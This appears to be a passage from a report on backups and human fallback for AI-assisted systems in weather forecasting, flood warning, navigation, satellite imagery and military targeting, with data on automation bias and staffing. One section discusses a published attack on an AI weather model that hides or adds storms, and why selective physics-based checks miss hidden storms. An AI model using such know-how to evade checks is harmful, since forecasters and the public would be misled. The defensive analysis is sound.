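Weather forecasting has the best backups, because ECMWF and NOAA run physics-based models every day alongside their AI models. But both types usually start from the same estimate of current atmospheric conditions, so they are not fully independent. Disaster agencies and navigators can use sirens, river gauges, radio beacons and motion sensors, though many places have let these lapse or never installed them. The law requires few of these backups, and the weakest is in targeting, where the US military treats a check of the underlying intelligence as optional.

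A backup is useful if it fails for different reasons from the main system, takes over quickly, performs well enough and has worked in a test. The judgements in this table are based mostly on how each system works, because few operators publish test results.

| Backup | Fails for different reasons? | Time to take over | What users lose | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model beside an AI one | Partly, as both usually share an analysis | None | Some accuracy | Every day |
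| Another country's forecasts | Mostly, though centres share satellites | Minutes to hours with an existing connection | Some accuracy and local detail | Every day, where services already use them |
| Identical second supercomputer | For fires and power cuts, but not for software faults | Minutes to hours | Little or nothing | Long in use |
| River gauges and sirens | Yes | Minutes | Hours or days of notice | Varies by town |
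| Radar satellites | Yes, for cloud and darkness | Hours to days | Detail, especially in cities | In many floods |
| eLoran | Yes | At once with a receiver | Height and some accuracy | In trials and a few countries |
| Inertial navigation | Yes | At once | Accuracy, more with each minute | Constantly, on aircraft |
| Several image suppliers | Only if different governments control them | Hours to days | Often sharpness | Under pressure in 2026 |
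| Vetting targets | Only if the second source is independent | About an hour per site | Speed | No public results |

### Running both types of model together

NOAA's HGEFS, which pools AI and physics-based forecasts, is more accurate than either set alone. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the AI ensemble's forecasts stay useful for a day longer than those of the physics-based GEFS, though in October 2025 Wang and colleagues had called the two comparable. Neither source gives a single figure for what pooling adds, so the gain is hard to state in days.

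HGEFS is a better backup for a failure of the AI forecasts than for a failure of the physics-based system. If the AI half fails, forecasters still have 31 physics-based forecasts. If the system that produces GEFS's starting conditions fails, both halves soon stop because they use the same conditions. HGEFS also forecasts only 10 days ahead, while its AI half forecasts 16.

The British blending experiment is a reason to keep weaker models running. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues got their best temperature forecasts from a blend of three ensembles, weighted 50% to the Met Office's UK model, 30% to ECMWF's physics-based model and 20% to its AI model. A blend that included the Met Office's coarser global model, which was less accurate over Britain than either ECMWF model, still beat the best single model up to eight days ahead.

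A blend can also hide a fault in one of its models. If a model with a weight of 20% suddenly forecasts temperatures 10 °C too low, the blended average falls by only 2 °C. That protects the public from most of the error, but someone who sees only the blend may not notice that a model has broken. A weather service therefore needs to compare the separate forecasts automatically as well as average them.

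ECMWF is testing a hybrid in which AI steers the large-scale weather patterns in its physics-based model. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) reports that steering extended the useful range of single forecasts by up to 12 to 18 hours outside the tropics and about a day and a half within them. The hybrid inherits the AI's large-scale errors, so ECMWF would still need the unsteered model as a backup, and would have to run it regularly to know that it still works.

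NOAA may link AI and physics-based models at an earlier step. Du, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)*, propose using AI models instead of the current physics-based model to produce the short forecast that data assimilation corrects with new observations. The change would save time, but an AI error in a region with few observations could enter the analysis and spread to the physics-based forecast meant to serve as a check.

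### Why checking only alarming forecasts misses a hidden storm

A weather service could save computing by running a physics-based model only when its AI model forecasts something dangerous. Imgrund and colleagues considered this as a defence against their attack on GenCast. The physics-based model can expose a storm that an attacker has added to the forecast, but not one that the attacker has removed, because the service wouldn't run it after a forecast of ordinary weather.

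Honest mistakes escape the check in the same way. Suppose a dangerous storm occurs on 1% of days. The AI model predicts 80% of these storms and the physics-based model 60%, each gives a false alarm on 1% of the other days, and their errors are independent. Over ten years, a service that always runs both would see roughly this:

| Which model predicts a storm? | Days with a storm | Days without one | Chance that the storm is real |
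|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 18 | Fewer than 1 | 98% |
| Only the AI model | 12 | 36 | 25% |
| Only the physics-based model | 4 | 36 | 11% |
| Neither | 3 | About 3,540 | Under 0.1% |

A service that runs the physics-based model only after an AI alarm would miss the four storms that only the physics-based model predicts. It would also save less than it seems to, because it would still have to keep the supercomputer, the software and the analysis ready. Running the model after an alarm would take time, which matters when people are waiting for an evacuation order. The main US physics-based model takes about 2 hours 40 minutes to produce a 16-day forecast.

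If an attacker hides a storm from the AI model, only the physics-based model predicts it, when otherwise both would have. In this example, nine out of ten warnings given only by the physics-based model are false. A forecaster who has seen dozens of these false alarms may dismiss the warning of a real storm.

### Why disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong

In the example, the two models disagree on about nine days a year, usually because one has given an ordinary false alarm. Imgrund and colleagues point out that a conflicting physics-based forecast doesn't prove an attack or even an AI error, since AI models sometimes predict extreme weather earlier and more accurately. They conclude that running both is not an adequate long-term defence. That is right if the physics-based model is meant to determine which forecast is correct, but constant comparison still reveals a storm missing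 from the AI forecast that a selective check would miss.

Trusting conventional physics-based models over AI by default can be dangerous. Meszaros reports that Google's AI model predicted Hurricane Isaias's landfall correctly from the start and the conventional models did not, so forecasters following that rule would have replaced a correct forecast with a wrong one.

Forecasters can look for evidence that neither model used. A third centre's forecast helps if it starts from a different analysis. Readings from aircraft, ships and weather stations also help. According to Modigliani and colleagues, ECMWF already uses these readings to detect errors in satellite instruments.

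People often have to act before forecasters can settle the question. A simple rule from decision theory is to take a precaution when

chance of the storm > cost of the precaution / loss that it prevents

If preparing shelters costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, officials should prepare them whenever the chance of a storm is above 10%. In the table, that includes days when only the physics-based model predicts one. A full evacuation costs much more, so officials might wait for stronger evidence.

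### What would be lost if physics-based models were retired

Neither ECMWF nor the US National Weather Service plans to retire its physics-based models. ECMWF says in its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) that it aims to combine them with AI models, not replace them, and the National Weather Service has given a similar assurance. But a government looking for savings could ask why it is still paying for physics-based models when an AI forecast uses a thousandth of the energy.

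Without conventional data assimilation, the AI forecasts would immediately lose their starting point. ECMWF's operational AI model still has a "hard dependency" on it, according to an ECMWF presentation (2026), which also describes standalone AI systems as not yet operationally proven. Assimilation takes about 40% of the computing in ECMWF's daily forecasting, so stopping only the physics-based forecasts could save at most 60% of that computing. Engineers would also still have to maintain much of the same model, because assimilation needs it for the short forecast.

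Some forecasts would get worse if ECMWF had to rely on its AI ensemble alone. According to *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble substantially outperforms the AI ensemble for wind near the ground, and it is the only one that can supply all the products users need at the required level of detail. Ports, wind farms and fire crews would be among the first to notice, because they depend on wind forecasts.

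Losing physics-based weather systems would harm future AI models. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told CBS News that much of AI models' skill comes from training on analyses, many of which came from physics-based systems. In March 2026 ECMWF began producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, with another version of its physics-based system. Without such a system, developers would eventually have to train models on an ageing record or on data made by other AI models.

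A smaller physics-based model could preserve most of the benefit. Doubling the distance between grid points cuts the computing to about an eighth. If physics-based forecasts use all the computing that ECMWF doesn't spend on assimilation, they take 60% of its total, and running them at 18 km instead of 9 km would cut that to 7.5% of the present total. ECMWF's ensemble used an 18 km grid until June 2023 (DellAcqua, Fuentes and colleagues, *One year of operational service in Bologna*). Forecasts at 18 km would be a poor replacement for today's but a tolerable fallback, especially if users received them every day and knew their weaknesses.

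An AI system that is fully independent of physics-based models could also serve as a backup for them. ECMWF is developing one that forecasts directly from observations, partly to protect itself against changes in the supercomputer market. Chip makers now design mainly for AI, so machines suited to physics-based models could become scarcer or more expensive. ECMWF would need to keep both systems to get that protection.

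Reducing the number of physics-based models carries a similar risk, even without AI. NOAA's *Legacy Model Retirement* describes a plan to replace older models with one shared system, after checking that its forecasts are at least as good and identifying who depends on the old models. A single system is easier to maintain, but a fault in it can affect every forecast it produces.

### Second computing sites and other countries' centres

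In 1999, NOAA's main supercomputer had two slower backups, which ran the forecasts at lower resolution whenever it failed. Using them caused significant disruption to customers, and that September an electrical fire broke out in the main machine, according to *Past, Present, and Future of HPC* (Michaud, 2025). NOAA then bought pairs of identical computers. It first kept both in one building, and later moved them 320 km apart, then 1,600 km and finally 3,540 km.

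NOAA's contract for its forecasting computers requires the system to be usable for operations at least 99.9% of the time, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year, and at least 99% of forecasts to be on time. The distance between the two sites protects NOAA against a fire, flood or regional power cut, but not against a software fault, because both machines run the same programs. NOAA used to run its forecasts on several computer designs and now uses one. A single design is easier to maintain, but a fault in it could stop both sites.

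NOAA is now moving this work to Google Cloud and expects to finish by December 2027. The agency says it will have fewer and shorter outages, and extra computing power during hurricanes (NOAA). The move would also make NOAA more dependent on Google, which already supplies the basis of AIGFS and the leading hurricane model. NOAA calls Google the "primary provider" but names no other. A contract dispute or a fault across Google's cloud could interrupt the physics-based forecasts and some of the AI ones at the same time. To reduce this risk, NOAA would need to keep a working copy of its model with another provider and run it regularly.

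ECMWF's two computer halls are on one site in Bologna. Its supercomputer consists of four self-sufficient clusters, according to ECMWF's *Our facilities*, so it can lose one and keep forecasting. Having several clusters would not protect it against a fire or flood affecting the whole site, as a fire did at OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg.

Engineers had divided the network between ECMWF's computers into parts that were meant to fail separately, but some had become so closely connected that faults spread between them, according to Burlakov and Bechini in *Evolution of the Bologna data centre network architecture*. ECMWF ran the network at reduced capacity while staff investigated. They then built an emergency route for sending out forecasts, which an operator can switch on without touching any cables. They expected to finish separating the parts by the end of 2026. ECMWF found these weaknesses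 only by running the network, which is a good reason to distrust an untested claim that two systems are independent.

If ECMWF lost the whole site, Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and others would still produce forecasts, because they run their own global models and data assimilation. Forecasters who already look at these centres' forecasts could switch within minutes. A company whose software reads only ECMWF's files might need days, and an AI model trained on ECMWF's analysis might need retraining. Ideally, a small weather service would download a second centre's analysis every day and occasionally run its AI model from it, so that staff know how much accuracy they would lose.

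### Gauges, sirens and radar satellites

Flood forecasters can already compare AI-based forecasts with physics-based ones. According to ECMWF's slides, the EU's Copernicus service does this in its European and global flood systems by drawing the forecast based on ECMWF's AI weather model as a line over the range from the physics-based ensemble. Users can see if the line leaves that range. Both forecasts may still be wrong if the data from rain gauges or satellites are wrong.

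A river gauge can reveal the error because it measures the water itself, but it gives much less notice than a forecast. If a flood travels downstream at 2 metres per second, a gauge 20 km upstream gives a town less than three hours. That is still enough time to move people to higher ground if someone receives the reading and can wake them.

Sirens can warn people without a phone network. When the Guadalupe River flooded in Texas in July 2025, more than 100 people died in Kerr County, which had no sirens along the river. Comfort, a town further downstream, sounded its recently upgraded sirens, and nobody died there. Comfort also had more time to prepare, so the sirens may not explain the difference. One of its sirens can sound automatically when a nearby gauge shows high water, so that warning doesn't depend on weather models, AI or the internet.

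People can't tell from a siren alone what the danger is. Maui had working sirens, but officials had no plan for using them in a fire and did not sound them during the one that destroyed Lahaina, Hawaii, in August 2023. The head of the island's emergency agency said people might have thought a tsunami was coming and fled inland, towards the fire. Officials did send phone alerts, but power and mobile outages kept many people from receiving them.

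Several warning channels reach more people than any one of them alone. Suppose a phone alert reaches 70% of a town, a siren 40% and battery-powered radio 30%, independently of one another. Together they reach 87%. If the phone network fails, the other two still reach 58%.

Tests show whether warning channels work. On Germany's national warning day in September 2020, many authorities sent alerts at once and overloaded the system, so the main warning app's alert arrived about half an hour late. Germany has since added cell broadcast, which sends one message to every compatible phone within range of a mast. It is much less prone to congestion, but it still fails if the masts lose power.

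Radar is the best backup to ordinary satellite images for mapping floods. A radar satellite sends out its own microwaves, so it can see through cloud and at night. Smooth water reflects the microwaves away from the satellite and appears dark. Flooded streets are harder to map because walls bounce the signal back to the satellite. A calm lake or a wet runway can also look like a flood.

The EU's Global Flood Monitoring service uses three separately developed algorithms to find water in radar images and combines their results by vote. This protects against a mistake in one algorithm, but all three use images from the same Sentinel-1 satellites. One of the two Sentinel-1 satellites failed in December 2021, and Europe didn't launch a replacement until December 2024. During those three years, many places were imaged from the same orbit every 12 days instead of every 6. Commercial radar satellites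 can fill such a gap if an agency already has a contract and software that can read their images.

### Navigation without satellite signals

A receiver that can use GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou is well protected if one of these systems fails, but it remains vulnerable to jamming because all four send weak signals on nearby frequencies. Solar flares can also disrupt all four. EIS Council therefore advises emergency planners to invest in different sources of position and time, and to include the loss of GPS in their exercises.

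Authentication helps against spoofing. Since July 2025 Galileo has offered a free service that lets a civilian receiver check whether navigation data came from its satellites. Each satellite attaches a code made with a secret key and reveals the key about half a minute later. The receiver can then verify the code, which a forger could not have produced before the key was released. The service doesn't help against jamming, and it can't stop someone from recording genuine signals and sending them on with a delay, which makes the satellites seem further away.

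Enhanced Loran, or eLoran, uses powerful ground transmitters and much lower frequencies than GNSS. Its signals are far stronger at the receiver and travel more than 1,000 km, so jamming them over a large area takes a big antenna and a lot of power. With local corrections, a ship can find its position to within about 10 to 20 metres. The system doesn't give height, which makes it less useful for a drone or a weather balloon. The United States switched off its older Loran network in 2010. Britain ended its eLoran navigation service in 2015 after neighbouring countries decided to close their transmitters, but it plans to build a new network. For now, most users in either country could not switch to eLoran in an emergency.

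Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Sensors measure every turn and acceleration, and a computer works out how far the vehicle has moved. Small errors accumulate. Over short periods, an accelerometer with a constant error b puts the position wrong by

½ × b × t²

after time t. With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the position is off by 1.8 metres after a minute and 180 metres after ten. That is enough to get a drone out of a small jammed area, but not to map individual buildings for half an hour.

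A drone or missile can correct this drift by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Some systems measure the height of the terrain, while others match camera images with satellite images. Terrain matching fails over flat land and open water, and image matching can fail if the stored images are old or a flood or earthquake has changed the scene. Combining inertial sensors with image matching works best when the vehicle crosses recognisable ground every few minutes.

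Aviation shows one way to keep a backup affordable. The US Federal Aviation Administration is closing many of its radio beacons, but plans to keep enough for an aircraft that loses GPS to reach a suitable airport within about 100 nautical miles (185 km). Pilots lose direct routes and some convenience but still have a way to land. Because the beacons remain in ordinary use, technicians find out when one breaks.

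### Several suppliers of images

Buying images from three companies gives little protection if one government can restrict all three, as the restrictions on images of the Middle East in 2026 showed. An agency that wants an independent source needs a supplier in another jurisdiction, such as France's Airbus or Finland's ICEYE, as well as the free images from the EU's Sentinel satellites. Even this may not be enough if the governments are allies with a shared reason to restrict the images.

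After a natural disaster, relief agencies can also get free images through the International Charter "Space and Major Disasters", an agreement among space agencies. The Charter doesn't cover wars, so it would not have replaced the missing images of Iran. It works best in emergencies where commercial companies are also most willing to share their images.

A second supplier is a usable backup only if the software can handle its images. A damage classifier trained on sharp colour photographs may do badly with images taken at a different angle and can't process radar images. An agency can test this in advance by mapping the damage from one past disaster with each supplier's images and comparing both maps with a ground survey. It should also store a recent image of every high-risk city, because change detection needs an image from before the disaster.

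### Vetting targets

For a fixed target such as a base or warehouse, the most useful backup is a check that doesn't rely on the target database. An analyst compares a recent image with one from when the database entry was last confirmed, and consults another source about what the building is now.

At Minab, the older image used for comparison had to date from before the fence went up, when the building was still part of the base. With a later image, the analyst might just have concluded that nothing had changed.

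The second source could be a public map, a local informant or intercepted communications. If it contradicts the database, or if no clear recent image exists, the safest rule is to delay the strike until someone resolves the problem. Commanders may resist the delay when they expect the enemy to move or attack first.

Moving targets leave less time for checks, and a commander deciding whether to attack a vehicle may have only minutes. A new image can confirm that the vehicle is there without showing who is inside. Watching the vehicle for longer or asking a second team to interpret the video would help more than checking a map.

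If Maven fails, the military loses both the system's recommendations and the checks that Palantir added to it after the Minab strike. The military therefore also needs a way to vet targets outside Maven, and should test that method by planting known errors in a practice list and counting how many the reviewers find.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring backups for AI. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to have appropriate protection against planted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is one way to comply rather than a general requirement.

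Most weather models probably fall outside these rules, because weather forecasting is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes software that sets priorities for sending police, firefighters and medical crews, so a damage map that ranks buildings for rescue teams could qualify. It also includes AI used as a safety component in running electricity, water or gas supplies. A grid operator's ordinary weather forecast may not count as a safety component, even if the operator relies on it heavily.

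The Act took effect in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to postpone the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028. So in December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind the developer of a rescue-mapping system.

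The EU's AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If an agency also uses a military mapping system for civilian disaster relief, such as guiding ambulances, that use can come under the Act and could therefore face stricter rules than the military use.

Another EU law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, addresses backups more directly. It requires many energy, transport and digital companies, and some operators of satellite ground stations, to plan for backups and recovery after an incident. The requirement covers lost data or a failed computer better than it covers a forecast that arrives on time but is wrong.

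The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing against an enemy trying to defeat the system, and designs that limit the likelihood and consequences of failures. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact with its operator, it must not choose new targets by itself.

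These rules would have done little to protect the school in Minab. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and Maven recommends targets to people who then choose a weapon. A Tomahawk that flies exactly to the coordinates it receives can meet every technical requirement even if those coordinates are a school's. The laws of war do require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever software they use, but they don't specify how recent an image must be or how many sources are enough, so the military has to set those standards itself.

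## Can people take over when the automated system fails?

People can take over from a failed system if they notice the failure, distrust the system's output, have other information, still know how to do the work, and have time to do it. Knowing when to distrust the output is hard, and people in experiments follow some wrong advice and reject some correct advice. The US National Weather Service and the military's targeting staff have both lost experienced people. Time can be even scarcer, since 20 analysts reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have less than half an hour for each.

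A takeover needs every step to work, so small weaknesses compound. If staff succeed at each of the five steps 90% of the time, the takeover works 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 80% per step, it works 33% of the time.

### Noticing the failure

Staff usually notice an outage at once, but they can miss a silent failure. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn of this in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, giving the example of software trained to find flooded buildings in Houston and then used in Germany or Russia.

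People may find it harder to notice a missing alert than to reject a false one. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read scans with AI help. When the AI wrongly reported nothing suspicious, the radiologists tended to search less thoroughly, but they handled its false alarms well. Analysts who search satellite images for damage do similar work, so they could be less likely to look in districts that an AI damage map leaves unmarked, though nobody has shown that the effect is as strong for them.

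Training helps people spot at least one kind of bad input, AI-generated images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested 32 professional intelligence analysts on real and AI-generated images. They had up to 30 minutes for each set of 40 and took about 27 seconds per image. Brief training based on many examples instead of fixed rules made them better at telling the two apart. The researchers tested them only immediately after the training, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasts.

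### Trusting too much and too little

People show automation bias when they rely too much on a machine, and algorithm aversion when they reject its advice without good reason. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each.

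After most answers, participants received a suggestion labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. They also read that this adviser had either been tested extensively or was still being tested. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

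These rates measure willingness to change an answer, which is only sometimes a mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at the mistakes directly in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and comparing them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey. The table covers the easier aircraft, which participants could identify without help.

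| Result with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow right advice, as a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The last row probably exaggerates how much more common distrust is than overtrust. Kahn and colleagues describe its trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But if 702 people each judged five easy aircraft and got AI advice 45% of the time, there would be about 1,580 trials with AI advice in total, almost exactly the number in the table. The row therefore probably includes many people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

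The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, because it persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while that description hardly affected the comparison group. Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. The study also didn't test whether people act when the system gives no warning. Some Maven users were relying on such warnings before the Minab strike.

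Volunteers may also be more likely than professionals to overtrust automated systems. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs.

Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both led to deaths. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after an automated system misidentified the aircraft. The crews worked in an organisation that tended to accept the machine's settings. In 1988, the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner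 as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

People can also come to distrust a system after seeing it make an error. In experiments that Horowitz and Kahn cite, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when it had beaten a human forecaster. Google's track forecasts for Hurricane Lowell jumped around, which could have had this effect even though their errors were smaller overall.

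How much people should trust an automated system depends on how accurate it is at that moment. Suppose an analyst is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and an AI is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the AI is right 79% of the time, so the analyst should usually defer to it. If a sensor fault cuts the AI's accuracy to 60%, it is right in only 39% of disagreements, and the analyst should usually overrule it. But the analyst can't tell from the disagreement alone which case applies.

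### Having other information

A person who sees only the AI's output has little basis for rejecting it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that the value of a human-AI team depends partly on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's. In its data, AI help raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. The stronger of two AI models would have done better alone than with the workers, so adding a person can make a good system worse.

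Flood forecasters have useful information of their own. Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* (2026) reports on a comparison of forecasts made from 2012 to 2022 at 50 river sites in California and Nevada. Professional forecasters working with conventional models generally predicted river flow and flood peaks better than machine learning did, especially at longer range, though machine learning could do better at very short range. The researchers attribute the forecasters' advantage to their ability to recognise model errors and allow for poor input data. But the two sets of forecasts also came from different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from people.

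*Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) compared 1,077 official forecasts of hurricane strength one day ahead with those of its own neural network. The official forecasts were off by 7.7 knots on average, and the network's by 9.0. The forecasters had many models to consult, so this comparison, too, shows only how well people forecast with working models.

Forecasters can learn a model's weaknesses before they need to overrule it. *AICON* (2026) describes how forecasters have compared a new German AI model with physics-based and other AI models in their daily work since September 2025. If the model later predicts something odd, they will have some idea whether it has made that mistake before.

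### Keeping the skill

Automation changes which skills people practise. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* shows this with the history of bombing. In the Second World War, the Norden bombsight helped a bombardier calculate when to release a bomb. In Vietnam, an operator pointed a laser at the target. By the late 1990s, the operator only had to enter coordinates for a GPS-guided bomb. Bombs became more accurate, but the person releasing one now depends on whoever supplied the coordinates.

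Skill in checking those coordinates has declined too. The retired general Jack Shanahan blames the military's long focus on counterterrorism, but the decline may have started earlier. Smith, a US Air Force intelligence officer, writes that the service abolished its targeting officer career field and cut training after the 1991 Gulf War. Maven can produce target lists with far fewer people, which makes the loss of skill easier to overlook, though AI did not cause it.

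The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought the requirement back in 2015, partly because an enemy could attack GPS. Officers who trained in between had to learn the method later or do without it. With a sextant, an officer can find a ship's position to within a mile or two if the sky and horizon are clear, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to guide a drone.

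Doctors may get worse at working without AI once they are used to it. Polish researchers reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 that doctors at four centres found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before they started using AI, but in only 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it afterwards. The patients and workload may also have changed, so AI may not account for the whole drop. Weather forecasters could lose skill in a similar way if they stopped making their own forecasts, but there is no comparable measurement for them.

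Organisations can also lose the people who would question a model. The opinion article *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather* (Mukunda, 2026) compares AI with Value at Risk, a measure that banks relied on before the 2008 financial crisis. It worked well in normal markets, so banks let it replace older ways of judging risk, and it failed when house prices moved in a way they hadn't before. The comparison shows how a good record can lead an organisation to remove its own checks, although it isn't evidence that weather services have done so.

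### Vacancies at the National Weather Service

The Weather Service lost more than 600 employees in 2025 through government cuts, not because AI had replaced them. The effects varied greatly between offices.

| Date | Staffing |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nearly half of forecast offices had 20% of their jobs vacant, twice the level of a decade earlier |
| Before the 2025 hurricane season | 30 of 122 offices had no meteorologist-in-charge, usually the most experienced person |
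| June 2025 | The Houston office had 11 vacancies, or 44% of its staff |
| December 2025 | Offices in more than half a dozen states still had vacancies, and some lacked nearly half their meteorologists |
| May 2026 | The agency had hired more than 200 meteorologists and hydrologists in six months and was recruiting another 206 |

The April figures come from *Nearly half of National Weather Service offices have 20% vacancy rates*. CNN reported the figures on missing chiefs, and The Texas Tribune reported Houston's in *Staff vacancies hit Texas weather offices* (2025). The Star Tribune reported the December vacancies. Dance, Jones and Graff (2026) reported the recent hiring in *Storm Season Is Here and the National Weather Service Is Short-Handed*.

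In June 2026 the National Weather Service was still filling hundreds of jobs and reorganising its forecasting, according to *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins* (Harvey, 2026). New staff fill the shifts but can't immediately replace the experience of people like its Houston chief, who had retired after 34 years with the agency.

Staffing matters most at night and in large storms. At least eight offices no longer had enough staff to cover their overnight shifts, according to a former head of the Tampa Bay office cited by Scientific American. Some might have to borrow staff from other offices. That works for a local problem, but if a failed AI model and a hurricane affect several neighbouring offices at once, none may have anyone to spare.

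### How much time is there?

If 20 analysts worked for 24 hours without a break to review 1,000 targets, they would have 28.8 minutes of analyst time per target. The actual time would be shorter because analysts need sleep and some targets need a second reviewer.

| Workload for 20 analysts | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, everyone works 24 hours | 28.8 minutes |
| 1,000 targets, 12-hour shifts | 14.4 minutes |
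| 1,000 targets, 12-hour shifts, two separate reviews of each | 7.2 minutes per review |
| 340 targets, 12-hour shifts | 42 minutes |

The last row matches the average daily number of US strikes in the first 38 days of the Iran war. Even at that rate, each target gets less than the hour that a careful check of a fixed site might take. A command would need 84 analysts on 12-hour shifts to spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in one day.

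This arithmetic conflicts with what experienced officials expect. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting targets on the first day of a campaign, The Decoder reports, but that is also when there are likely to be the most targets. Defense One reports that AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds, and argues that the school strike shows targeting now moves faster than people can validate it. If AI speeds up only the work before review, the reviewers become the bottleneck, and commanders have to slow down, add reviewers or accept weaker checks.

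People have much more time to take over from some systems than from others. A hurricane forecaster has six hours between official forecasts and can work around a missing model. Google's earthquake alerts give at most tens of seconds of warning, so nobody can check an alert before it goes out or take over from the system during an earthquake. People can only improve it between earthquakes.

### Could automation free experts for difficult cases?

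Automation can also give experts more time. The director of analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in Warrior Maven's *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* that the agency's analysts may spend as much as half their time on familiar activity in places that everybody is already watching. If software watched those places, analysts could study unfamiliar ones. Sometimes people can't do the work unaided. The meteorologist Paul Markowski told Public Source that new weather radars could produce terabytes of data a minute nationwide, far more than anyone could look at.

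A controlled experiment shows that AI can improve experts' work without saving them effort. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-week experiment in 2022 in which two groups predicted tornadoes, hail and damaging wind over the next few hours. Both groups had an experimental physics-based system, and one also had machine-learning estimates of the danger from each storm. Each group included two Weather Service forecasters and four to six other participants, and people switched groups during the week.

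Forecasters with the AI estimates did better for wind, hail and tornadoes. On a score that rewards catching severe weather without too many false alarms, the Weather Service forecasters improved by 20–25% for wind and hail and by over 50% for tornadoes, though there were few tornadoes. On days when the AI-assisted forecasts were poor, the unassisted ones were poor too, which suggests that the AI wasn't making good forecasters do worse. But forecasters with AI looked at more products and were not significantly more confident.

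Automation can save time if it sorts cases well. In the earlier example, software flags 107 of 1,000 targets as possible civilian sites. Twenty analysts each working one 12-hour shift could spend an hour on each flagged target and still have almost nine minutes for each of the others. Without the software, they would have 14.4 minutes for each target, including the most doubtful.

Experts may not help much with difficult cases, however, if they see the AI's answer first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions that were hard for an AI model, which got 76 of 122 wrong. People were shown the model's two best answers, and they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They seemed less likely to over-rely on the AI when they were given smaller parts of a question without its answer. A targeting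 reviewer could likewise describe a building from a recent image before seeing how Maven had labelled it.

Experts who handle only difficult cases could also lose some of the skills they need for them. An analyst who never looks at ordinary military bases has less sense of what an unusual one looks like. Agencies can reduce this risk by having experts do some routine cases by hand.

### What a useful drill would test

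A drill that just switches the AI off tests only how well and how quickly people take over. A fuller drill would test every step, including whether anyone notices a silent failure.

| Step | What the organisers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Replace some output with plausible errors, without warning | Time until someone reports a problem |
| Trust the right output | Mix wrong output with correct output | Wrong output rejected and correct output accepted |
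| Find other information | Remove the usual second source | Whether staff find one that doesn't share the error |
| Use the skill | Switch the AI off for a whole shift | Accuracy compared with a normal shift |
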